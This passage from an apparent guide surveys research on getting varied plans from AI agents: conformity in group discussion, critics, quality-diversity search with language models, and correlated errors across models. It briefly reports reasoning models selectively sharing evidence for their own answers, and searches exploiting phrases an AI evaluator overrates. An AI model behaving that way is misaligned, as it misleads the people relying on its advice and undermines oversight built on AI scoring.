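Suppose every agent that speaks up reconsiders when all the others disagree ($\rho = 1$), and 80% of reconsiderations lead to the correct answer. Then $\gamma = 0.6$. If half of the agents that withhold also adopt the majority's answer, $c^* = 0.6/1.1$, or about 0.55. The table shows what happens to 100 correct agents in a much larger group over one round. It ignores a one-round delay before published answers take effect, which does not change the threshold.

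| | $c=0.4$, $a=0.5$ | $c=0.7$, $a=0.5$ | $c=0.7$, $a=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agents at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Withhold and adopt the wrong answer | −20 | −35 | −7 |
| Speak up, reconsider and go wrong | −12 | −6 | −6 |
| Wrong agents that change to the correct answer | +48 | +24 | +24 |
| Correct agents after the round | 116 | 83 | 111 |
| Critical rate $c^*$ | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

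The correct answer disappears in the second case. In the third, the agents withhold just as often, but few adopt what they publish, so the correct answer remains and spreads.

### What changed the outcome

Mansuri and colleagues ran the task with three different instructions. The first asked for honest answers and told the agents that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". The second gave no guidance, and the third told the agents to value cohesion and avoid contradicting the group. Withholding rose as the pressure to agree increased. The further a group's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less discussion improved on a vote taken beforehand.

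Models that reason step by step before answering remained above their critical rates under all three instructions, including the honest one. They withheld less often than the other models, but their private answers moved too readily to the majority. Switching reasoning off had no consistent effect on withholding. It lowered internalization or left it unchanged, and it raised both net correction and the gain from discussion in all six models tested, including gemini-3.8-flash, whose reasoning could only be set to low. Reasoning models also tended to share evidence for their own answer and keep back evidence against it.

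The researchers tested for cause and effect by controlling the answers that four models published. When software replaced every agent's public answer with the visible majority answer, the gain from discussion nearly vanished. When the software published each agent's private answer instead, only gpt-4o-mini improved, because the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private.

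That last result suggests "withholding" is a misleading name for much of what happened in the newer models. The measure counts every agent that moves to the majority's answer, including those persuaded by new evidence. The model also underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong start, because it leaves out the private notes that agents share. The main pattern held on two of three other sets of problems, HiddenBench and the medical MedEInst, but was unclear on MuSiQue, where agents answer in free text. The finding that discussion helps less when agents conform is therefore better supported than the exact threshold.

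### Keeping plans that planners abandon

Planners can write different plans in the first round and all endorse the same one by the third. This may help when the goal is to pick one answer, but it leaves the director fewer plans to choose from. The surest remedy is to collect every plan before any discussion and show the director all of them, whatever the planners later agree on. The planners can still comment on the plans during the discussion.

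If the planners must discuss, the experiments by Mansuri and colleagues support telling them that dissent is valuable and asking each one for its final recommendation in a separate private query. The private query will help only with models whose public and private answers differ. Turning reasoning off during the discussion is also worth trying, but planners should probably keep it on while writing their plans, since reasoning tends to help a model working alone.

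The strength of the dissenter's evidence matters too. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue ruled out one option, and most on MedEInst, where even the crucial clue was weak compared with the shared case description. For a dissenting planner, interviews in which former customers explain why they left would be stronger evidence than a general remark that times are hard. In the mathematical model, the threshold also disappears if each agent sees only one other agent's answer at a time, because no majority can then outnumber a lone correct answer. Planners could apply this idea by commenting on plans in pairs, but the experiments did not test that.

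### Critics that object to everything

A critic told to find fault will find it in good plans as well as bad ones. The objection "this may cost more than expected" applies to every plan on the appliance menu, so it doesn't help the director choose. "A supermarket could drop the company after one season" is more useful because it applies mainly to own-brand supply. A quick way to test an objection is to see whether it also fits another plan.

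Carping criticism can also reduce the number of options people consider. *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995) describes an experiment in which participants read a report criticising a recommended decision, in either an objective or an emotional, "carping" tone. Objective criticism led to better decisions. Groups that met face to face and read the carping version considered the fewest alternatives and reached the worst solutions, yet needed the fewest votes to agree. This supports telling an AI critic to be factual. But the experiment varied the tone of the criticism, and an AI critic can make indiscriminate objections in polite language.

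Han and Martelaro designed their critic to sound hostile, and one student felt that it attacked every aspect of the design. The students labelled about half of its objections useful and a quarter not useful, so someone has to sort the objections before acting on them. A user can make sorting easier by having the critic review all the plans without knowing which one is ahead, name the evidence that would settle each objection, and report when it has no serious objection. The user can also include a disguised plan that succeeded at another company. If the critic condemns that plan as strongly as the rest, its objections are little help in telling good plans from bad ones. These checks are based on common sense rather than experiments.

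### Weak rivals that flatter the favourite

A rival plan can make a menu of plans look varied while leaving the director with only one serious choice. Suppose one plan is a polished premium strategy and the other is a low-price plan that has no budget and closes the factory within a month. The director will choose the premium strategy and may wrongly conclude that competing on price was considered and rejected on its merits.

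This is most likely when the session that recommended the favourite also writes the rival. Mansuri and colleagues put their private query in a separate call because a model that has just committed to a public answer tends to stay consistent with it. Reasoning models can also share evidence selectively, which is a similar risk. For both reasons, a fresh session should write the rival from the full briefing, without seeing the favourite and with the opposite assumption stated as fact. The rival should also get the same template, length and number of revisions, so that the favourite does not win just because it is more polished.

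An evaluator can test whether a rival is serious by scoring every plan twice, once on each assumption. The scores below are invented:

| Plan | Score if former customers would pay more | Score if they will buy only the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Premium range | 8 | 3 |
| Serious low-price plan | 4 | 7 |
| Weak low-price plan | 2 | 3 |

The serious plan beats the premium range if its own assumption holds. The weak plan only ties with the premium range under that assumption, so a planner should rewrite it before the director sees it as an option. If several fresh sessions and someone who knows the trade all fail to produce a low-price plan that passes, the company may have no good way to compete on price. The director should then see that conclusion and the reasons for it instead of a token low-price plan.

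## Searching for the best plan of each kind

A serious low-price plan may score below five premium plans, and an evaluator that keeps only the highest scores will discard it. Quality-diversity search avoids this by sorting the plans it finds by kind and keeping the best one of each. Moon and colleagues evolved personas with a similar aim, but quality-diversity search evolves the plans themselves.

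### How MAP-Elites works

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, the best-known method. The user chooses a quality score and a few descriptors, which are features on which the solutions should differ. For a robot, the score might be speed, and the descriptors height and weight. The user then divides each descriptor into ranges, and the combinations of ranges form a grid of cells. The archive is this grid with the best solution found so far in each cell.

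If $b(x)$ is the cell that plan $x$ belongs to and $f(x)$ is its score, the search looks for the best plan in every cell $c$:

$$x^*_c = \arg\max_{x \,:\, b(x) = c} f(x)$$

An ordinary search looks for the single plan with the highest $f(x)$ anywhere. In pseudocode, MAP-Elites is short:

```
archive = empty grid
for each starting plan:
    place(plan)

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = a random plan from the archive
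    child  = alter(parent)
    place(child)

place(plan):
    cell  = the plan's position on the descriptors
    score = the plan's quality
    if archive[cell] is empty or score > the occupant's score:
        archive[cell] = plan
```

Comparing within cells matters because one scale can be unfair to whole categories. Mouret and Clune credit earlier researchers with the analogy that racing butterflies against bears doesn't help find the fastest butterfly.

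Keeping weaker solutions can also help find the best one overall. In one test, small neural networks had to detect patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel image. With the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites found a better top network than an evolutionary search that selected only for performance. The ancestors of good networks often came from distant parts of the grid, so a search that kept only the highest-scoring networks at each stage might have missed them. The data were preliminary, and the task tends to mislead searches that always follow the best score.

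### A worked example

Suppose the appliance company runs a search on a 3 by 3 grid whose two descriptors are first-year cost and reversibility. Cost is low (under €1 million), medium (€1 million to €5 million) or high (over €5 million). A plan is easy to reverse if the company can stop within three months at little loss, partly reversible if stopping takes up to a year and loses some money, and hard to reverse otherwise.

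The archive starts with two plans, which an evaluator has scored out of 10. The premium range has high costs, is hard to reverse and scores 7. The chefs' limited editions have medium costs, are easy to reverse and score 6. The search then takes five steps, with invented scores:

| Step | Plan picked | Altered plan | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chefs' editions | Sell limited batches of refurbished appliances online | Low cost, easy | 4 | Kept, because the cell is empty |
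| 2 | Refurbished appliances | Make basic appliances for two supermarkets on a one-year contract | Medium cost, partial | 7 | Kept, because the cell is empty |
| 3 | Premium range | Launch the premium range with a new brand identity | High cost, hard | 6 | Discarded, because the occupant scores 7 |
| 4 | Supermarket contract | Convert the whole factory to supermarkets' own brands | High cost, hard | 8 | Replaces the premium range |
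| 5 | Refurbished appliances | Promise a year of free repairs to returning customers | Low cost, partial | 5 | Kept, because the cell is empty |

The archive now looks like this:

| | Easy to reverse | Partly reversible | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Refurbished appliances (4) | Free repairs (5) | – |
| Medium cost | Chefs' editions (6) | Supermarket contract (7) | – |
| High cost | – | – | Own-brand factory (8) |

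The refurbishment plan has the lowest score of the seven, and the search kept it only because no other plan is as cheap and as easy to reverse. The rebranded premium range scored two points higher, but the search discarded it because its cell already held a better plan. If the evaluator had kept the five highest-scoring plans instead, the director would have had no option costing less than €1 million. The refurbishment plan was also the starting point for the much better supermarket contract.

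Researchers usually report two results from such a search, coverage and the QD-Score. Coverage is the share of cells filled, and the QD-Score is the sum of the scores in the filled cells. Coverage rose from two of nine cells to five, and the QD-Score rose from 13 to 30.

A cell can be empty because no plan fits it or because the search has not found one. For example, it may be impossible to spend over €5 million and then withdraw within three months at little loss. A low-cost plan that is hard to reverse does exist, since the company could license its brand to another manufacturer for ten years, but the search has not found one yet.

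### Giving the work to a language model

Traditional evolutionary searches change parts of a solution at random, which works for a list of robot dimensions but turns a written plan into nonsense. A language model can make a meaningful change, such as rewriting the premium plan so that the company could stop after three months. It can also read the result, assign it to a cell in the archive and score it. According to *MadEvolve* (2026), this kind of archive has become a core component of systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which language models repeatedly rewrite computer programs.

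Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on texts with no objective score in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. One language model wrote stories about a spy and a politician, and a second rated where each story fell between romance and horror and between a happy and a tragic ending. The second model also answered a yes-or-no question about each story's quality, and the probability of its answer was used as the quality score. Over 2,000 steps, the search got higher QD-Scores than four simpler methods.

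The advantage was much smaller when people rated the texts. The search had a QD-Score of 0.772, compared with 0.767 for repeatedly prompting the model with the same three example texts. The simpler method's texts had a slightly higher average quality rating, 4.13 compared with 3.90. The raters were co-authors and colleagues, but they did not know which method had produced each text.

Bradley and colleagues then had GPT-4 write, classify and rate poems on a grid of five genres and five tones. The search reached a QD-Score of 130 in 200 steps, compared with 76 for 200 poems requested without guidance. However, it never found some kinds of poem, such as limericks. Naming a target genre and tone in each rewriting request fixed this, but the search then did no better than asking for a good poem of a random genre and tone, except with an older version of GPT-4.

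Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a user can move directly to any cell. A planner can usually follow a request for "a plan that costs under €1 million and that the company can stop within three months", so for a small menu, such as a grid of nine cells, it is simpler to write nine such requests, generate a few drafts for each, check that they fit the request and keep the best. Evolution is more useful when nobody can describe in advance what a solution in a given cell would look like.

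### When one model does every job

If the same model writes the plans, assigns them to cells and scores them, it can fill the grid without producing much variety. For example, when told to make the premium range easier to reverse, it may add the sentence "the company can withdraw at any time" but leave the factory investment unchanged. It may then put the revised plan in a different cell because of that sentence, so the grid holds the same plan twice under different labels.

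Scoring has a similar problem. If the model gives typical text higher scores, as preference training tends to make it do, the archive will hold the most conventional plan in each cell. A model that misses a legal obstacle when writing a plan will probably miss it again when scoring.

Searching for high scores makes these errors worse, because the archive keeps the plans that the evaluator overrates. Suppose 20 equally good plans fall into one cell, and the evaluator's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The archive keeps the plan with the highest score, which will be overrated by about 1.9 points on average. A second, independent score would remove this bias, but not if the search had found phrases that the evaluator always overrates.

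Bradley and colleagues suspected that their search had done this. The AI's quality scores mostly agreed with people's, but the correlation fell among texts the AI scored between 0.995 and 1. Repeating the scoring would not have revealed such a problem. GPT-4's ratings of the same poem never varied by more than a point, but they could still have been wrong. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several evaluators with different weaknesses, which helps only if their errors are not strongly correlated.

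It is safer to have the planner write the alterations and a different model or a person assign each altered plan to a cell, based on its budget and commitments, without seeing the planner's target cell. Someone who took no part in the search can then rescore the final plans.

### An archive of planning policies

In *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an archive of policies to help an AI agent change its approach when it got stuck. Each policy was a set of written rules for how the agent should gather information, judge its progress, choose actions and respond to repeated failure. The agent had to find objects in a simulated house and carry them to a destination within 2,000 steps.

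The search created new policies by inserting rules from some policies into others and rewriting them based on earlier successes and failures. It ran each policy in the simulator and placed it on a 10 by 10 grid according to two descriptors. The first was the share of actions that gathered information, and the second was the share of relevant actions that moved the task forward instead of backtracking or repeating something useless. Each policy's score combined success and efficiency.

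During a task, the agent followed one policy at a time. If it made no progress for ten steps, the system returned to the last checkpoint and switched to the policy farthest away on the grid that it had not yet tried there. Success rates with GPT-4, averaged over two sets of objects, were as follows:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rule-based planner, no language model | 0.28 |
| Archive, but no switching during the task | 0.31 |
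| CoELA, an earlier language-model agent | 0.39 |
| Archive, with switching that ignores distance on the grid | 0.41 |
| Archive, with switching to a distant policy | 0.47 |

Having many policies helped little until the agent could switch between them. Switching added 0.10, and choosing a distant policy added another 0.06. Only the second gain is direct evidence that using different policies helps, because the agent also returned to the checkpoint when it switched. In a separate navigation test of 1,839 episodes, adding a similar archive raised the success rate from 35.2% to 37.3%.

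Some of the grid's 100 cells can only hold bad policies, however long the search runs, so the grid is less varied than it looks. This is because a policy with a low value on the second descriptor rarely makes progress on the task, which means that descriptor partly measures quality.

For a company, the experiment suggests keeping the archive after the director has chosen a plan. If sales have not recovered by an agreed date, the managers can try the archived plan that differs most from the one that failed. Unlike the simulator, which restored its checkpoint, the company cannot get back the money and customers it had last year. This is a good reason to use reversibility as a descriptor.

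### Mixing models in one search

A search can only store what its planner writes, so a cell can stay empty permanently if the planner never writes anything that fits it. *DEI* ("Diversity in Evolutionary Inference"; Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested whether a mixture of models fills more cells. The task was Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. The two descriptors were how much of the memory a program touched and the program's length multiplied by its survival time.

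The researchers compared three arrangements with almost the same number of model calls. In the first, one model ran a single search with 250 calls per round. In the other two, four searches ran side by side with 62 calls each per round, using either four copies of one model or four different models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5). After each round, every search sent its best program to the other three, which used it as an opponent and stored it if its cell was empty. At the end, they merged the four archives and kept the best program in each cell.

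| | One model, one search | Four copies of one model | Four different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 63.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| QD-Score | 20.46 | 29.85 | 45.90 |
| Programs received from other searches that belonged in an empty cell | – | 9–35% | 42–48% |

Four copies filled no more cells than one search, so running searches in parallel did not by itself broaden the results. The mixture filled 37% more cells than the copies. The last row helps explain this difference. Programs from a different model were much more likely to belong in a cell that the receiving search had left empty.

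The QD-Scores are less reliable. A graph caption in the paper gives the four copies the highest QD-Score, which contradicts the paper's table and main text. Programs' fitness also depended on battles against opponents that the searches had produced, so equal scores from different arrangements may not mean equal strength. Coverage avoids both problems. However, the published coverage figures don't separate the four models, so the mixture may have beaten the average model without beating the best one.

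Donaghy and Rastogi also tested each search's best program against programs written by people. Claude Sonnet 4.6's best program won or drew 85% of these contests when the model searched alongside different models, 82.5% when it searched alongside copies of itself and 77.5% when it searched alone. All four models did best when searching with different models, but several of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers note that their evidence covers only Core War.

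### Choosing the descriptors

A search creates variety only along the descriptors that someone chose. In the worked example, converting the factory to own-brand production replaced the premium range because both were expensive and hard to reverse. A director would want to see both plans, since they rely on opposite assumptions about what customers want. A search can also keep too many similar plans, filling the whole grid with premium plans at different prices.

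Bradley and colleagues saw a similar effect in their stories. When the descriptor was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, which nobody had specified as a feature to vary.

Someone choosing descriptors for plans can start with the table of what would have to be true for each plan to succeed. If every plan assumes that customers would pay more, "what the plan assumes about customers" should be a descriptor. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) instead describes software that infers the descriptors from people's judgments about example solutions.

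A language model can also propose descriptors. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) had GPT-4o suggest four moments in a robot's movement and four things to measure at each, such as the gripper's position when it first touches a mug. This gave 16 descriptors. The search kept a separate grid for each, so a movement replaced in one grid could remain in another.

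They then counted how many cells the successful movements filled on a grid that experts had designed:

| Task | 16 suggested descriptors | One suggested descriptor | Experts' own descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 376 | 141 | 6 |
| Open a drawer | 334 | 97 | 113 |
| Turn on a tap | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Slide a mug | 141 | 138 | 110 |

Using many grids helped a lot on the first two tasks and little or not at all on the others. Results on the first two varied widely between runs. The experts' descriptor did badly even on its own grid because few early movements succeeded, so the search had little to build on. Garrabé and colleagues expect the experts' descriptor to overtake the suggested ones in a longer search.

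The appliance company could likewise keep one grid for cost and reversibility, and a second for what a plan assumes about customers and which part of the business it changes. The premium range would then stay in the second grid. Separate grids also take less work to fill, since two 3 by 3 grids have 18 cells, while one grid with all four descriptors has 81. If a model suggests the descriptors, a person should still add others.

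### The cost of scoring many plans

MAP-Elites needs many evaluations, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledged in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. Figures from *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) give an idea of how many. The study searched for different correct database queries to answer each of 1,000 questions a user might ask. A small language model wrote the queries, and software ran each one to check its result. A separate model labelled each query's approach, and a program combined that label with details of the query's structure to determine its cell.

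The search generated 72,000 queries, of which just over half were correct, and filled 2,708 cells across all the questions. The first 8,000 queries, which were ordinary samples, filled 1,132 cells, or one for every seven queries. The next 64,000 filled another 1,576, or one for every 41, even though the search prompted for approaches it had not yet found.

The extra work increased variety. Moussa and colleagues compared the archive with correct answers from 72,000 ordinary samples, using a fixed rule that the search had not used. Two answers to the same question took different approaches 66.2% of the time in the archive and 45.5% among the ordinary samples.

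The archive can also be reused to train a model. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model produced about 3.0 distinct correct approaches in 128 attempts at a question. It produced 9.1 when it also practised on the archive during training, and 7.4 when it practised on ordinary samples instead.

A director building one menu cannot spread the work in this way. The database queries took about 27 attempts per filled cell. At that rate, a grid of nine cells would take about 240 plans, and a manager spending ten minutes on each would need about 40 hours to score them. A grid of 81 cells would take about 360 hours. Company plans may need fewer attempts because their cells can be much broader, but the scoring time still rises quickly with the number of cells.

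### Tasks with automatic checks and plans without them

The searches differ most in where their scores come from:

| Search | Who or what alters a solution | Who or what assigns the cell | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Household transport | Language model, with rules for combining policies | Counts of actions in a simulator | Success and efficiency in a simulator |
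| Core War | One or more language models | Measurements in a simulator | Battles in a simulator |
| Database queries | Small language model | Larger language model and a program | Running the query |

In the last three, a program that doesn't run or an agent that drops its load gets a bad score no matter how good its plan sounds. These checks can be wrong, since a faulty query may return the right answer on one database by chance. But they take few resources and depend little on the model's own evaluation of the plan.

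A company strategy or a public policy has no such test, because its results take years to appear and appear only for the option that someone carried out. A model's score for a strategy mainly measures how convincing the strategy sounds, so a long search guided by such scores may produce nine persuasive plans instead of nine good ones.

Some parts of a plan can still be checked reliably. Software can test whether the budget adds up and the factory has enough capacity, and a lawyer can rule out plans that break a contract. These checks can remove bad plans before a manager reads them, but they are little help in predicting which of the remaining plans would work best.

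MAP-Elites compares a new plan only with the one already in its cell, so managers only have to say which of two plans of the same kind they prefer, such as two cheap, reversible ones. This is easier than rating a cheap trial and a factory conversion on the same scale.

A small version of the search could therefore use three drafts for each of nine cells. A second model or a person would check the cells, and the managers would compare at most 18 pairs of plans. This version doesn't rely on a model's scores, but the managers may share a bias towards familiar strategies, so it would be worth having someone from outside the company repeat a few of the comparisons.

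## Using models that differ in data, training or architecture

Sessions of one model share its factual errors, even when their prompts vary widely. Planners that run on different models might make different mistakes. They might also find approaches that a single model misses, as happened in the Core War experiment.

There is better evidence on whether different models make different mistakes than on whether they propose different approaches, because researchers can test models on thousands of questions with known answers. These tests show that models' errors are correlated, meaning that models get the same questions wrong more often than they would by chance. A second model usually adds something, but less than it would if its errors were independent of the first model's.

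### What can differ between two planners

| What changes | Example | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Settings or prompt | One model with a new persona or temperature | Everything the model learned in training |
| Post-training | The reasoning and general-purpose versions of Olmo 3 | The pretrained model and most of its factual knowledge |
| Base model | An older and a newer model from one developer | Much of the training data and many of the developer's methods |
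| Developer | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Public web text and many of the same benchmarks |
| Data or architecture | A forecasting program that learned only from the company's sales records | Possibly nothing except the briefing |

The rows run roughly from the smallest difference to the largest, although nobody has measured them all on one scale. The last row combines a new architecture, or internal design, with new training data, and the two changes may have different effects. New data can correct a false belief in a model of any architecture, but a model with a new architecture can still learn that belief if it trains on the same text.

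Having different vendors is weak evidence that two models are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two AI systems may have in common, including training data, ancestry, post-training, the surrounding tools and the standard they check their work against. Changing the vendor changes the post-training and perhaps the ancestry, but vendors usually train on much of the same public text. Some also build on another company's model, as NVIDIA did when it adapted Meta's Llama 3.3 to make Nemotron Super. A director could buy strategy software from three firms and find that all three products use the same model.

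Models from different companies may be connected in ways that aren't public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, yet the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

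That comparison was part of a much larger one, in which Kim and colleagues took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face and Helm. For every pair of models, they selected the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Leaving out correct answers matters because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

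| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement found | 42.3% | 60% |
| Increase for models from the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase for models with the same architecture | 7.6 points | Not available |
| Increase if both models' accuracy is one standard deviation above average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

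The increases come from a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer. Someone who seeks varied advice by picking the best model from each of three companies will therefore tend to get models whose errors are more alike. The architecture figure is harder to interpret because many models with the same architecture probably also descend from the same pretrained model.

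However, random guessing is a low baseline. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so two people who both fail a question would also often choose the same wrong option. The most accurate models get only the hardest questions wrong, and these may include more questions with one very tempting option or a mistake in the answer key. Part of the increase in agreement with accuracy could therefore come from the questions rather than from the models becoming more alike. A comparison with pairs of people would help separate these explanations.

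A 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which both Kim and colleagues and Ghanem describe, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a different measure. The measure adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and takes into account the probability each model gave to each option. Goel and colleagues argue that this finding weakens the case for using AI models to oversee other AI models.

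The pattern continues in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Weak models, the worst of which scored 57.7%, also lowered the vote's accuracy because they counted as much as strong ones.

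Manrique and colleagues found that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote gets it wrong. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. Checking only whether a large set of options contains a good one is therefore not enough to judge the set.

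The study also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and the groups matched ability more closely than vendor. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure counts agreement on correct answers, which strong models are bound to share.

### The effective number of models

A simple formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra models. Suppose $N$ models each answer a yes-or-no question, and $X_i$ is 1 if model $i$ answers yes and 0 otherwise. If every answer has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of answers has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

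$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{1}{N^2}\Bigl[N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\Bigr] = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The average of $n$ independent answers has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be as informative as the actual group:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}, \qquad \lim_{N \to \infty} N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\rho}$$

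| Models | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.52$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 1.9 |

The last column uses real data. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) asked five locally run models whether each of about 63,500 Linux software packages was relevant to cryptography. The models answered yes 8.2% of the time. If their votes had been independent, the number of yes votes per package would have had a variance of 0.378, but it was 1.17, 3.1 times as large. That ratio equals $1 + (N-1)\rho$, so the correlation $\rho$ is about 0.52 and the five models were equivalent to $5/3.1 \approx 1.6$ independent ones. At that correlation, even a hundred models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

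However, this $\rho$ measures the correlation between all votes, including correct ones. Five perfect models would vote identically on every package, giving $\rho = 1$ and an effective number of 1 even though they shared no mistakes. The figure of 1.6 therefore shows how much the votes overlapped, and the models' errors may have been more independent than it suggests. Measuring the independence of the errors would require calculating $\rho$ from errors on cases with known answers.

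Hirsch and colleagues labeled 390 packages by hand, which let them test the majority vote. They used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed packages and false alarms. At first the vote scored 0.72, below the best single model's 0.77. After they rewrote the prompt for each model, the vote scored 0.86 and the best single model 0.84. They had used the same 390 packages to improve the prompts, so both later scores are probably too high.

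The effective number of models applies to averages and votes, such as five forecasts of next year's sales. It does not count strategies.

### Why adding models cannot remove every error

Correlation also limits how accurate a group can become. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved this for an idealised group in which every model is equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. Each question has a hidden level of ease $U$, which affects all the models, and each model $j$ also has its own random luck $\xi_j$. Both follow a standard normal distribution. Model $j$ makes an error if

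$$\sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j < \tau, \qquad \tau = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the accuracy of a single model and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a very large group, individual luck averages out. More than half of the models are then wrong whenever $\sqrt{\rho}\,U < \tau$, so even the best way of combining their answers fails with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

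If each model is right 80% of the time, an unlimited number of models combined would still be wrong on 3.0% of questions at $\rho = 0.2$, 12.8% at $\rho = 0.55$ and 17.3% at $\rho = 0.8$. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine errors, so it can't be used interchangeably with the figure from the software packages.

Turkmen and colleagues measured an average $\rho$ of 0.55 among 12 models on medical questions. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. On general-knowledge questions, it was about 0.8 within families and 0.6 to 0.7 across them. Changing the developer therefore reduced shared errors, but a lot of correlation remained.

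The researchers then tested ways of choosing a small group of models. Their method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds whichever one provides the most new information about the right answer. On the medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 17% for the best model alone. A method that put more weight on avoiding similar answers chose some models with only 66% to 67% accuracy, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. Strong models from different families worked best, but adding four models to the best one reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point.

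### Independently written programs

Drafting a plan is more like writing a program than choosing one of four options, because plans and programs can go wrong in many ways. Software engineers have long hoped to use this variety of errors in N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer takes the majority output. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

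*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometry.

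Ghanem cites the standard explanation, from Eckhardt and Lee, that some inputs are hard for everyone. If $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a newly written program fails on input $x$, two separately written programs both fail with probability

$$E[\theta(X)^2] = \bigl(E[\theta(X)]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta(X))$$

Suppose separately written programs each have a 50% chance of failing on the same tenth of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs, but they do so on 2.5%. Planners have the same problem if, for example, their briefing omits something they all need to know.

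Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed a first screening of 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently.

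Most of the failing programs had the same fault. Two of the specification's conditions require checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several agent systems. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

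Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. One very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting is good at removing such an outlier. But voting cannot correct a fault that two of the three programs share. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, apparently those that expose the circle mistake.

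*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the model, programming language or prompt makes failures more independent. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages, given either a plain request, a request to reason step by step, or a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests and calculated how well groups of the remaining programs would do in a majority vote.

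| Programs in the vote | Share of groups that passed every test | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 88% | – |
| Five from the same model | 94% | 24% |
| Five from at least two models | 91% | 44% |
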